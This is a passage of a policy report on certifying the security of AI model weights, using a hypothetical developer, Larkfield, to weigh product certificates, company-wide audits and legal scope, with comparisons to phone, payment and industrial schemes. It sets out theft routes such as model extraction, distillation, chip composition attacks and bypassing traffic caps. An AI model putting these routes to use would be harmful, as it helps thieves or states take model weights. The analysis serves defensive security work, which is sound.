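Certifying the model file itself would achieve nothing, because a file has no defenses for a testing laboratory to examine and an unencrypted copy works as well as the original. A laboratory could test how much outsiders learn from a model's answers. RAND lists two attacks that use those answers. *Model extraction* recovers the weights from them, and *distillation* trains a second model to imitate the first. RAND suggests defenses such as adding slight random noise to the output, but considers them less reliable than most of its other measures. The test result would also depend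 on the service around the model, such as how many requests it accepts from one customer.

The key store is the easiest part to certify, since vendors already sell validated hardware security modules. To stop people with valid logins from taking the weights, RAND proposed a module that holds the weights themselves and runs the model inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The device could answer prompts and do limited fine-tuning, but it would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND called this design far more robust than anything else in its report, though in 2024 it knew of no working example. One unsolved problem was how such devices would share weights with each other during training. RAND also wanted the enclosure to meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", apparently a mistake, since the standard's highest level is 4.

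A *network encryptor* has a clear boundary and one job: it sits at the edge of a site and encrypts everything sent to another site. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry group, requires encryptors validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. It also requires two in series, from different suppliers, in case one has an undiscovered flaw. That seems a sensible amount of trust to place in a certificate after ROCA and EUCLEAK. The draft leaves open whether even several validated encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state.

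### A cap on outbound traffic

The hardware cap on outgoing data in RAND's SL4 benchmark could be as simple as a low-bandwidth cable. RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size. For Larkfield's 1-terabyte file, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 1.6 kilobytes a second. A thief who sent out only the 250-gigabyte compressed version would need five years. Because the cap works even if nobody notices the thief, Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the backstop for their other controls against theft over the network.

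This device may be the best candidate for a product certificate because it does one simple thing and should rarely need an update. A tester can feed data into it as fast as possible and measure what comes out. Common Criteria laboratories already evaluate a similar product, the *data diode*, which passes data in only one direction. The certificate would not cover whether Larkfield has put a cap on every cable or chosen a sensible limit.

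The cap suits the training cluster and the checkpoint store much better than the public service. At four characters per token, 1.6 kilobytes a second is about 400 tokens a second, enough to serve eight customers at 50 tokens a second each. Larkfield could divide its inference fleet into groups with separate caps, but an attacker who controlled five groups could take the compressed model in a year.

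Even the checkpoint store needs an exception, because sending a finished model to the inference fleet under the cap would take 20 years. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry large transfers on encrypted physical media. Someone must have the authority to order such a transfer, and a thief could try to bribe or impersonate that person.

### AI chips with confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to hide decrypted weights even from the machine's administrator, which makes it attractive for protecting the copies in the partner's cloud. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the aim as separating the owners of the model, the owners of the data and the company that supplies the computers. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced the feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

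*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how the memory is isolated. The server's main processor, from Intel or AMD, creates a *confidential virtual machine*, a software-based computer whose memory the host's administrator cannot read. At startup, this virtual machine and the AI chip agree on shared encryption keys. To send weights to the chip, the virtual machine encrypts them and places them in a *bounce buffer*, a region of ordinary memory where the administrator can read only encrypted data. The chip retrieves the data and decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory, which the host cannot read.

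The developer also has to know that the chip is genuine and has these protections switched on. The process for checking this is called *attestation*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstruct how it works on the H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for it.
2. At startup, the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It combines its secret with measurements of that firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
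3. Software in the virtual machine requests a report, which contains 64 records. Each has a hash, a short fingerprint of some piece of firmware or configuration.
4. The software checks the signature, asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

Larkfield could make its key store release the data key only after a server passes this check and a similar one for the main processor. A stolen server login would then no longer be enough to get the key.

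A passing report shows that the expected code is running, but that code may be unsafe. RAND therefore sets further conditions for using confidential computing at SL4. The key that encrypts the weights must never leave the protected environment. That environment may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's response. The hardware must also withstand physical attacks, and RAND noted that the AI chips of 2024 did not.

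According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's design covers software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a probe on the connection between the processor and the chip, but still excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Denial of service doesn't help anyone steal weights, but the exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks matters. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or memory. They consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which should deter most criminals, but a state with a billion-dollar budget could buy many chips to practice on.

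Protection also varies between chip generations. Hopper's eight-chip mode leaves traffic between the chips unencrypted, and NVIDIA says it removed that encryption to improve performance. The later Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested had 80 gigabytes of memory each, so eight could not hold Larkfield's full model. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of its newer Rubin chips, but that is the vendor's own claim.

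Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University checked some of the H100's protections from the position of a hostile administrator. They read every address in the chip's 16-megabyte control space. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA does not publish what each of these fields does. They also found that the chip and its driver encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the metadata readable. An attacker could use this metadata to follow the activity and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands.

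None of this gives the attacker the weights. However, the researchers could not assess the data path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its chips, because the relevant code is closed. They also stress that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also defeats the chip's protection. Other researchers have found several flaws in both Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines.

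Much of today's assurance comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs the certificates and publishes the reference values. In ISO/IEC's terms, attestation is therefore closer to a declaration than a certification, though it would be hard to forge. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave certifications outside the scope of their paper. Buyers can search NIST's register for a FIPS validation, but it would cover the chip's cryptography, not whether an administrator can bypass the memory isolation. For assurance about the isolation, they would need a Common Criteria certificate whose Security Target claims it.

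### A whole inference server

Certifying a complete server would require the evaluator to examine the processor and the AI chips together. It could also cover the management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians take full control of a server remotely. NVIDIA says that in confidential mode its chips block the controller's access to customers' data, and a laboratory could test that claim.

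The software is harder to certify. RAND thought popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages. A vendor could leave the software out of the Target of Evaluation, but attackers would then go after it. A server is a good product to certify only if it is a sealed appliance that takes in prompts and returns text, which is close to the device RAND proposed.

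### What certified parts would stop at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield buys certified versions of all these components. It puts a validated key store and capped links around the checkpoint store, caps the training cluster, and installs encryptors between its sites. Its own inference fleet and its partner's cloud use attested AI chips. The table assumes that each product works as certified and that Larkfield has configured it properly. RAND's attack category is in brackets.

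| Attack | Place | Effect of certified products | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief carries off the disks (physical access) | Checkpoint store | Block | The disks hold only encrypted weights |
| A spy taps the line between data centers (access to networks) | Own inference fleet | Block | The encryptors make the traffic unreadable |
| The partner's administrator reads the server's memory (supply chain) | Partner's cloud | Narrow | The chips shut out the administrator's software, unless the processor has a flaw |
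| An intruder exploits unpatched software and sends the weights out (unauthorized code) | Training cluster | Narrow | The cap stretches the theft over years |
| An attacker finds a flaw in the key store's login check (undermining access control) | Checkpoint store | Narrow | Evaluators search for such flaws but miss some |
| An attacker alters the software that runs the model (AI-specific) | Own inference fleet | Narrow | Attestation can expose altered code, but not bad code that Larkfield approved |
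| An attacker steals a storage administrator's login (credentials) | Checkpoint store | Leave open | The login gets the key, and may allow a bulk transfer that avoids the cap |
| A rival bribes a training engineer (human intelligence) | Training cluster | Leave open | The engineer already has access and could carry out a drive |
| A thief takes a laptop with a compressed copy (bypassing security) | Research laptops | Leave open | None of the certified products protects the laptop |
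| The evaluator's IT supplier copies the file (supply chain) | Outside evaluator's machine | Leave open | Larkfield's products are not there |
| A customer trains a rival model on the answers (AI-specific) | Own inference fleet | Leave open | The customer uses the service normally |
| A specialist opens a chip and reads its memory (physical access) | Partner's cloud | Leave open | The vendor excludes this attack |

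The twelve examples were chosen to cover every place and every category, so the number of rows in each group does not measure the risk. Certified products help most when an outsider has to defeat the device itself, and least when the attacker has someone's legitimate access or finds a copy of the weights elsewhere. They can still make bribery harder. For example, Larkfield could set its key store to require two people's logins. A laboratory could test that one login is not enough, but not whether the two people are colluding.

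### The case for product certificates

A Common Criteria evaluator tries to break into the product, unlike an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor or a CMMC Level 2 assessor. An evaluator of AI chips could also see more of the design than independent researchers can. Gu and colleagues had to piece together parts of it from patents and intercepted messages, but a vendor seeking a high assurance level must show the laboratory its design documents. The laboratory could therefore examine the CUDA path that the researchers had to mark as unknown.

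Every buyer of a certified product can reuse the result of its evaluation. Larkfield, its cloud partner, its outside evaluator and its competitors might all use the same model of chip. If a thorough evaluation found a flaw in the chip before sale, that flaw would never reach any of them. But they would also share any flaw the laboratory missed, as the card makers that built on Infineon's chips did.

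The developer also has no opportunity to sway the laboratory. In an audit, well-prepared staff can make a weak practice sound better than it is, but Larkfield would not take part in the evaluation of an AI chip. The chip's vendor would take part, and it could write a Security Target that leaves out physical attacks. Buyers could prevent this by writing a Protection Profile for AI chips that includes RAND's conditions and refusing chips that do not meet it. They would have to start early, because Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop.

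The most ambitious argument is that certified hardware could prevent stray copies altogether. If Larkfield had decrypted its weights only inside attested chips that ran approved code, its two researchers could not have put copies on their laptops. That is a good reason to develop RAND's device. But Larkfield would have to move all its work with the weights into such hardware, including debugging and interpretability research that now relies on full access. Someone would also have to check that it had moved everything, and a laboratory that evaluates chips would not do that.

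### Where the certificates stop

AI hardware and its software change faster than evaluations can follow. NVIDIA's confidential mode for Hopper reached general release in February 2024. An EAL4 evaluation begun then and lasting one to two years would have finished between early 2025 and early 2026. By August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur were describing Blackwell, which protects the links between chips differently. That month, NVIDIA (2025) issued two editions of its release notes for the software, the second with a new firmware version that enabled a confidential mode on Blackwell. Like users of FIPS modules, Larkfield would often have to choose between the certified version and the current one. This problem matters less for a cap on outbound traffic, which has little software to update.

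The protection also depends on what the buyer does. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that users "might (and should)" run their own attestation, but a careless buyer can skip it or send the weights anyway after a failed check. NVIDIA's chips also have a developer mode that keeps the encryption on but opens performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the chip is doing. A certificate would presumably cover only the stricter mode, and Larkfield's engineers would have a reason to switch to developer mode whenever the model ran slowly.

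Secure parts can also combine into an insecure system. Thiergart and colleagues warn of *composition attacks*, in which an attacker combines operations that are each permitted. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of numbers within the chip, and another sends the customer the contents of the memory that normally holds the model's answer. An attacker who controls the order of operations could use the first to copy weights into that memory and the second to send them out. An evaluator who tested the operations separately would pass both, because each is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

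The argument supports requiring certified products for particular jobs. Validated key stores and encryptors are worth having now. A certified traffic cap should be the next priority, because it is simple to test and limits the damage from several kinds of attack. AI chips need a demanding Protection Profile, since they offer the main technical protection for weights on machines the developer does not control. But a product certificate cannot support a claim that a developer's weights are safe, because a laboratory evaluating one component would not learn about weaknesses elsewhere, such as the two laptops.

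## Could certifying the whole developer protect model weights?

A certificate covering all of Larkfield would at least let an auditor examine the two laptops. Real AI developers already hold organization certificates, but the published scopes describe the services those developers sell.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have certified

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), last updated in July, is a table of products and the schemes that cover them. It lists eight products for businesses, schools and software developers, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the Codex coding assistant and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Six are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a companion privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701, and the other two are each in scope for only two of the three. Separate versions of ChatGPT and the API for government customers come under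 FedRAMP at the Low and Moderate levels, while RAND's SL4 measures include the High level.

OpenAI described an information security management system for its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu when it announced its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate on its *Trust Portal*. Its latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI also complies with the payment card standard PCI DSS, but only for the parts of ChatGPT that handle certain payments.

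Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, and ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. It does not list FedRAMP. ISO/IEC 42001 is a newer standard for managing AI that follows the same pattern as ISO/IEC 27001, with policies, risk assessments and named people responsible. When it announced the certificate, Anthropic (2025) described processes for designing, developing and deploying AI systems responsibly. Those processes start before a product is sold, but Anthropic did not mention in the announcement who can copy a model.

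Neither company's public pages mention training clusters or the storage of weights. These may still be in scope, and some copies of the weights are probably partly covered. According to the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), all processing for Anthropic's API takes place in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". If that environment includes the servers that run Claude, it includes weights in memory. The accountants may then have tested the controls on who can log in to those servers, which would protect the weights as well as customers' prompts. But customers ask for SOC 2 reports mainly to learn whether their own data is safe, and an engineer who copied the model without touching the prompts would not have harmed those customers.

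The system description in the SOC 2 report might show which systems are in scope. OpenAI gives its report to customers with an account on the portal, and Anthropic takes requests for its documents, so a large customer may know more than the public does. The training clusters are even less likely to be in scope, because they do not serve customers. A developer that included them would pay for more auditor-days to cover systems its customers had not asked about.

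### What an auditor can miss by examining one part

Certificates like these can be accurate and still mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes outside audits of AI developers' safety and security claims, with access to confidential information. It recommends that auditors treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis, because an auditor who examines only one part can be right about that part and wrong about the company's risk. The paper calls this an *abstraction error* and describes four ways it can happen.

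*Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible model and overlooking the others. Developers keep many checkpoints, internal research models, early versions for partners, and customized models, and sometimes transfer weights to a customer's data center. An auditor could correctly report that Larkfield's inference fleet is well protected without learning that 60 checkpoints exist.

*Configuration drift* makes a correct finding out of date. Most of the paper's examples concern a model's behavior, which changes when the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Weight security can change in the same way, for example if a network engineer lifts the cap on outbound traffic for an urgent transfer and forgets to restore it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They suggest thoroughly reviewing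 slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, adding reviews after events such as a release or an incident, and constantly monitoring settings that change daily with automated tools. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor may return only once a year.

Safe parts can also form an unsafe whole, as in the composition attacks on AI chips.

The error most relevant to weight theft is *boundary mismatch*. A developer may protect its public API well, with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while leaving its training systems, weight storage or internal code more exposed. A thief who takes the weights from storage bypasses the API's protections. The scopes that OpenAI and Anthropic publish cover the customer-facing side, so the certificates provide little evidence either way about whether their internal systems are weaker.

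To avoid these errors, the paper recommends that lead auditors study a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records can reveal models that nobody mentioned. If Larkfield's chips had been busy for three weeks and no one could say why, an auditor might suspect an unannounced training run whose weights are missing from the register.

The paper has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Several work for organizations that assess AI systems and could gain from a market for audits, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. The four errors, though, are easy to check against ordinary experience in security.

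### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four *AI Assurance Levels*, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Like the assurance levels in Common Criteria, these measure how thoroughly someone has checked, whereas RAND's security levels measure how strong the protection is. An AAL-3 auditor could therefore conclude with great confidence that a company's security is poor.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main evidence | What could still escape |
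|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests through the API, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to important systems, staff interviews, samples of internal records | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
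| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips | Methods of evasion that no one has thought of |

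Brundage and colleagues say the cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty." The highest estimate is small compared with the billion dollars or more that some developers spend on research in a year.

At Larkfield, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the register of five places where the weights are kept. An AAL-2 auditor would interview staff, and one of the two researchers might mention the laptops. An AAL-3 auditor could search every device and read the network logs. Accounting for chip use would not help, because copying a file takes almost no computing power. An AAL-4 auditor would also offer rewards to employees who report a theft, which might persuade a colleague of the two researchers to speak up.

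In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and expected it to be feasible by mid-2026, but they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and they counted this review among the first AAL-1 audits. The review dealt with what a model might do, so it is a precedent for giving outsiders access to a developer's confidential material, but not for checking who can steal the weights.

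Deeper audits create a security problem because they give more outsiders full access to a model, which they could leak or lose. The paper suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors, and that different auditors see different parts. These measures would make an auditor much safer than Larkfield's outside evaluator, who took a copy away.

### Should the law cover companies or models?

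A related debate concerns which developers a law should cover. The usual approach is to cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, often 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for covering large AI developers as companies instead, for example those that spend more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

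Critics of compute thresholds object that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics because it used more computing on each answer. There are also disputes about how to measure training compute, such as whether to count failed runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data.

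Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules about the handling of a particular model would not cover a developer that might let a foreign state steal a research secret, hire a saboteur without proper checks, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. They compare drugs with banks. A pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because its maker gets careless, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Weights are more like a bank's products in this respect, because one bad decision about access can expose them even though the file has not changed.

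Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that banking and labor law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be easy to notice. The second, harder objection is that dangerous abilities could spread to models from many smaller developers. They concede that rules for the largest companies might then be inadequate, though still necessary, and say they have no very good answer for the remaining risk.

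*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a month earlier by a working group that advised the state's governor, took a different view. It called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm could build an influential model. Tests such as the number of employees could miss leading AI developers and catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending mostly avoids these problems, but one set at a billion dollars a year would still miss a developer that builds a powerful model for less.

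Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, shares the doubts about compute. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will pass 10^26 operations by 2030, although lawmakers meant that threshold to cover only a handful. But she would still base coverage on the model, using its capabilities instead of compute, and have a federal center update the definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is premature because experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities. They also fear that developers would have a reason not to look for a capability if finding it brought them under the law.

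The disagreement matters less for certification than it appears, because a law can use one test to decide who needs a certificate and another to decide what the certificate covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves describe a compromise in which training one sufficiently large model brings all of a developer's risky activities under the rules. Their spending test would still miss some organizations that hold weights. Larkfield's evaluator has 30 employees and will never spend a billion dollars on AI, but it holds a full copy of the model. A law would have to cover such recipients directly or make the developer responsible for them.

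### Why a company-wide audit can miss a theft

ISO/IEC 27001 auditors do not try to break into the organization's systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend making attack exercises central to security audits because testers can chain together small weaknesses that would each pass a checklist. They also warn that financial auditors have missed large problems by concentrating on procedure, and that the public often believes an audit rules out fraud when auditors promise much less.

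Adding attack exercises would meet much of this criticism, whether a scheme certifies products or organizations. A company is still harder to test than a device. In three months, a team can try most of the attacks it knows on one security module, but only a fraction of the ways into a company with 400 employees, several suppliers and new software every week. If the team failed to get in, that would be stronger evidence of security than a clean audit, but only for the routes it tried.

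The auditor's independence is another weak point. After the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, critics blamed audit firms that depended on a few large clients. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier AI firms in the United States, so an auditor that specialized in them would have few clients. Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the developer pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

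A wide scope also spreads the auditor's attention thinly. Under the usual rules for ISO/IEC 27001, the starting point is about 12 auditor-days for a hundred people and only about 15 for four hundred, so each person in the larger company gets less than a third as much of the auditor's time. Suppose all 400 Larkfield employees have a laptop and the auditor inspects 40 at random. The chance of picking at least one of the two that hold weights is

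$$1 - \frac{360}{400} \times \frac{359}{399} \approx 0.19$$

or about one in five. For a 90 percent chance, the auditor would have to inspect 274. Larkfield could instead run a program that looks for very large files on every laptop, and a scheme could require that search. An auditor following general rules for all kinds of business has no particular reason to think of it.

Finally, Larkfield can show an auditor its contract with the cloud partner and the reports that the partner sends, but it cannot let the auditor into accounts that its own engineers cannot enter. Even an AAL-3 auditor's authority to examine everything comes from the developer's agreement, so the partner would have to agree too. If the partner is much larger than Larkfield, it may refuse.

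### Three scopes for Larkfield

An organization certificate can cover the commercial service, as in the published examples, or everything Larkfield runs. It can also be scoped by data flow, so that it covers the systems that handle the weights, as CMMC covers those that handle CUI.

| Place | Commercial service | Everything Larkfield runs | Scope by data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Out | In, apart from the rented building | In, with the building's guards and locks |
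| Checkpoint store | Probably out | In | In, with the key store |
| Own inference fleet | In | In | In |
| Partner's cloud | Only the contract and the partner's reports | Only the contract and the partner's reports | In, and the partner needs its own assessment |
| Research laptops | Out | In, but a sample may miss them | In, if someone finds the copies |
| Outside evaluator's machine | Out | Only the contract | In, with the evaluator's IT supplier |

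If Larkfield certified only its commercial service, it could truthfully call its product certified even if a thief copied the checkpoints. The auditor might learn of the checkpoint store by asking how the finished model reaches the inference fleet, but Larkfield could keep the store out of scope by treating it as an internal supplier with a service agreement.

Certifying everything that Larkfield runs would cover the store, the cluster and the laptops, as well as departments such as payroll and sales. If the scope were defined by data flow, the people covered at Larkfield would be the 77 engineers and administrators with access, the two researchers, and whoever looks after security. That is perhaps a quarter of the staff, so the auditor could spend more time on each person. The scope would also include outsiders, whom a company-wide certificate covers only through contracts.

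A scope defined by data flow still depends on where Larkfield believes the data goes. Larkfield's register leaves out the laptops, and CMMC's ordinary rules would do little to correct the mistake. At Level 2, the laptops would be Contractor Risk Managed Assets, so the assessor would normally read the policy that forbids weights on them and check nothing else. Under the stricter Level 3 rule, Larkfield would have to secure hundreds of laptops to the full standard or make it technically impossible to copy weights to them. The second option is cheaper and would have prevented the problem.

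The scheme would also need a definition of weights. Government agencies decide what counts as CUI, and contractors still complain about inconsistent markings. A rule that protected only complete, full-precision files would not apply to the compressed copies on the laptops. The definition should therefore include checkpoints, compressed and fine-tuned versions, and partial files large enough to be useful.

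The partner's cloud would be the hardest part to include in the certification. Under CMMC, the Pentagon can hold cloud providers to FedRAMP's requirements because it pays for the work. FedRAMP exists to protect government data, so a scheme for weights would need to add its own requirements, such as having the cloud provider tell the developer who has accessed its model.

Some routes to a model fall outside all three scopes. A customer can train a rival model on the answers from Larkfield's model without ever holding the weights. The group that gained access to Claude Mythos reportedly used information leaked from a supplier of training services to work out where to look. Such a supplier may hold neither weights nor passwords, so a scope based on data flow would leave it out unless the scheme also protected details of how the developer sets up its systems.

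### Weights can stay in one place, but know-how cannot

A narrow certification scope suits weights because a developer can confine such large files to a few guarded systems. The know-how behind them is spread much more widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found it in code on hard drives, in documents and messaging tools, and in the memories of researchers, executives and many other staff. The experts they consulted rated getting it through people, such as from a careless remark at a conference, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

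This know-how is valuable because it reduces the computing needed to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned several years of such improvements could train a comparable model with far less hardware than they would otherwise need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal know-how, compared with the 38 in RAND's earlier report on weights.

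Their main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing information, people and systems so that few people know the whole recipe. At the lower levels, this resembles what any careful company does. At the higher levels, developers might need shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. These measures affect daily work much more than securing a file does, and some may be impossible without a government's help.

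A scheme that traced know-how the way CMMC traces CUI would soon cover every researcher's laptop, inbox and conversations, and so almost the whole research organization. A scheme for weights can have a much smaller scope and set stricter requirements within it. Someone who has the weights can infer some of the techniques behind them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat adequate protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting know-how. They accept, however, that a developer might aim for SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its know-how.

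A government that mainly fears a stolen model in the hands of criminals would get more from an assessor who checks everywhere the weights go, including the partner's cloud. If it fears that a rival state will learn to build such models itself, it has to look at the whole company. About 320 Larkfield employees have no access to the weights, and most could be left out of an assessment of weight security. Any of the 320 who attend research meetings would belong in an assessment of how the company protects its know-how.

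## How have other schemes joined product and organization certificates?

An assessor who followed Larkfield's weights through the company would lack the equipment and time to attack its key store and AI chips, while the laboratory that attacked them would not examine Larkfield's laptops. Phone networks, card payments, factories and medical software have the same problem, and someone in each field has tried to let one kind of certificate rely on the other.

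### Phone networks

A few vendors make most of the world's mobile network equipment, and hundreds of operators buy it. The operators' trade association (GSMA) and the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks (3GPP) set up the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) so that one examination could serve all the buyers.

Auditors selected by the GSMA first visit the vendor and examine how it develops and maintains its products. They check, for example, whether it reviews source code, controls who can change the code, and tells customers about security fixes. A test laboratory then tests one release of one product against 3GPP's requirements for that type of equipment. In one test of a 5G base station, the laboratory sends a control message with a false integrity code, and the station must discard the message. The laboratory also scans the equipment for known vulnerabilities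 and feeds it malformed data to see if it crashes.

The vendor must also give the laboratory evidence that it built this release under the audited process. One audit can therefore support many product evaluations until it is due for renewal. NESAS produces reports that operators judge for themselves, but Germany's BSI has built a formal certification scheme on top of it. The original design let a vendor's own laboratory do the testing if it held the right accreditation, which is less independent than testing under Common Criteria.

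The British review of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, shows how much depends on the depth of the examination. Huawei funded a center in England that read the source code of the equipment the company sold to British operators, and a board led by a British intelligence official supervised the center. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering. One base station's software contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, the encryption library. The center also could not confirm that the code it had read was the code running in the network.

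Huawei passed NESAS audits and tests the next year. It had promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, so its processes may have improved. The NESAS evaluation may also have been less thorough, since NESAS laboratories do not normally read source code. Governments that kept Huawei out of their 5G networks mostly worried about the Chinese state's influence over the company, which the audits and tests do not examine.

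### Payment cards

The payment card industry has the most complete set of certificates. The large card companies founded a joint council in 2006, and it publishes a separate standard for each layer.

| What the assessor examines | Standard | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terminal | PIN Transaction Security (PTS) | A laboratory that the council recognizes |
| Payment software | Secure Software Standard | An assessment company that the council has qualified |
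| The software maker's development process | Secure Software Lifecycle Standard | An assessment company that the council has qualified |
| Terminals, encryption and key handling as one service | Point-to-Point Encryption (P2PE) | A specialized assessment company |
| The merchant's own environment | PCI DSS | An outside assessor for the largest merchants; most others assess themselves |

The layers save merchants a lot of work. In a shoe shop with ordinary terminals, card numbers may pass through the till and the shop's network, so PCI DSS applies to both. With a P2PE service, the terminal encrypts each number as it reads the card, and only the payment provider can decrypt it. The shop then answers a few dozen questions instead of a few hundred. It must keep a list of its terminals, inspect them for tampering and train its staff, but it can largely leave its network out of the assessment.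 The shop relies on the provider's P2PE validation, which relies on the terminal's PTS approval.

Encrypting card numbers before they reached the checkout registers would have left the thieves at Target little to steal, since they read the numbers from the registers' memory. This works because a shop never needs a readable card number. A server that runs an AI model needs readable weights, so encrypting them on the way in does not take the server out of scope.

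Certifying software went less smoothly. Under an earlier standard, PA-DSS, assessors validated fairly traditional payment applications, and vendors needed a new review for many of their changes. This suited software released once or twice a year much better than software updated every week. The council retired PA-DSS in October 2022 in favor of the two software standards in the table. A vendor whose development process passes an assessment may now assess some changes to its validated software itself. An outside assessor still assesses the first version of each product.

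The council has also repeatedly told merchants that using validated software does not make them compliant with PCI DSS. A merchant can install a validated application and still leave the default password in place, or turn on a debugging log that records card numbers.

### Factories and power stations

Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves and drive motors. The international standard IEC 62443 divides responsibility for their security among the companies that make, install and operate the equipment, and has separate parts for each.

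Several programs certify against the standard. An automation industry institute runs one of them, ISASecure, and accredited private companies do the assessments. They audit a maker's development process and issue a certificate for it. To certify a component, such as a controller, or a complete control system, they then examine its security functions, read its development records and scan it for vulnerabilities. If the maker already holds a process certificate, they do not audit the process again.

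IEC 62443 has four security levels, abbreviated SL like RAND's but on a separate scale. Level 1 concerns accidental misuse, and level 4 concerns attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources and high motivation. The standard distinguishes the *target* level, which a part of the plant needs, from the *capability* level, which a product can provide when configured properly, and the *achieved* level, which the installed system actually provides. For example, a plant whose controller can require a second login factor has still not achieved the corresponding level if its operators all share one login so that nobody is locked out during an emergency.

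Component and system certificates cover the security that equipment is capable of providing. An assessor has to examine the plant itself to establish what security it has achieved, but for a long time most certificates covered only equipment. ISASecure has only recently added a program for operating sites. Its assessors can take the capabilities of certified equipment into account, but they have to examine how the operator has divided the network, configured the equipment and organized its staff. Sites are harder to certify than controllers because no two are alike, many contain equipment older than the standard, and an operator cannot shut down a refinery for a month of testing.

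In 2022 the security company Forescout published 56 flaws in products from ten industrial vendors. Many were elementary, such as weak login checks. About three quarters of the affected product families had some kind of security certification. Forescout blamed narrow evaluation scopes and testing that checked whether a security function was present without trying hard to get around it. Some of the certificates came from programs older or narrower than the current IEC 62443 ones, so the three-quarters figure does not measure how well IEC 62443 works, but Forescout's explanation is still relevant to that standard.

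### The FDA's attempt to approve software makers

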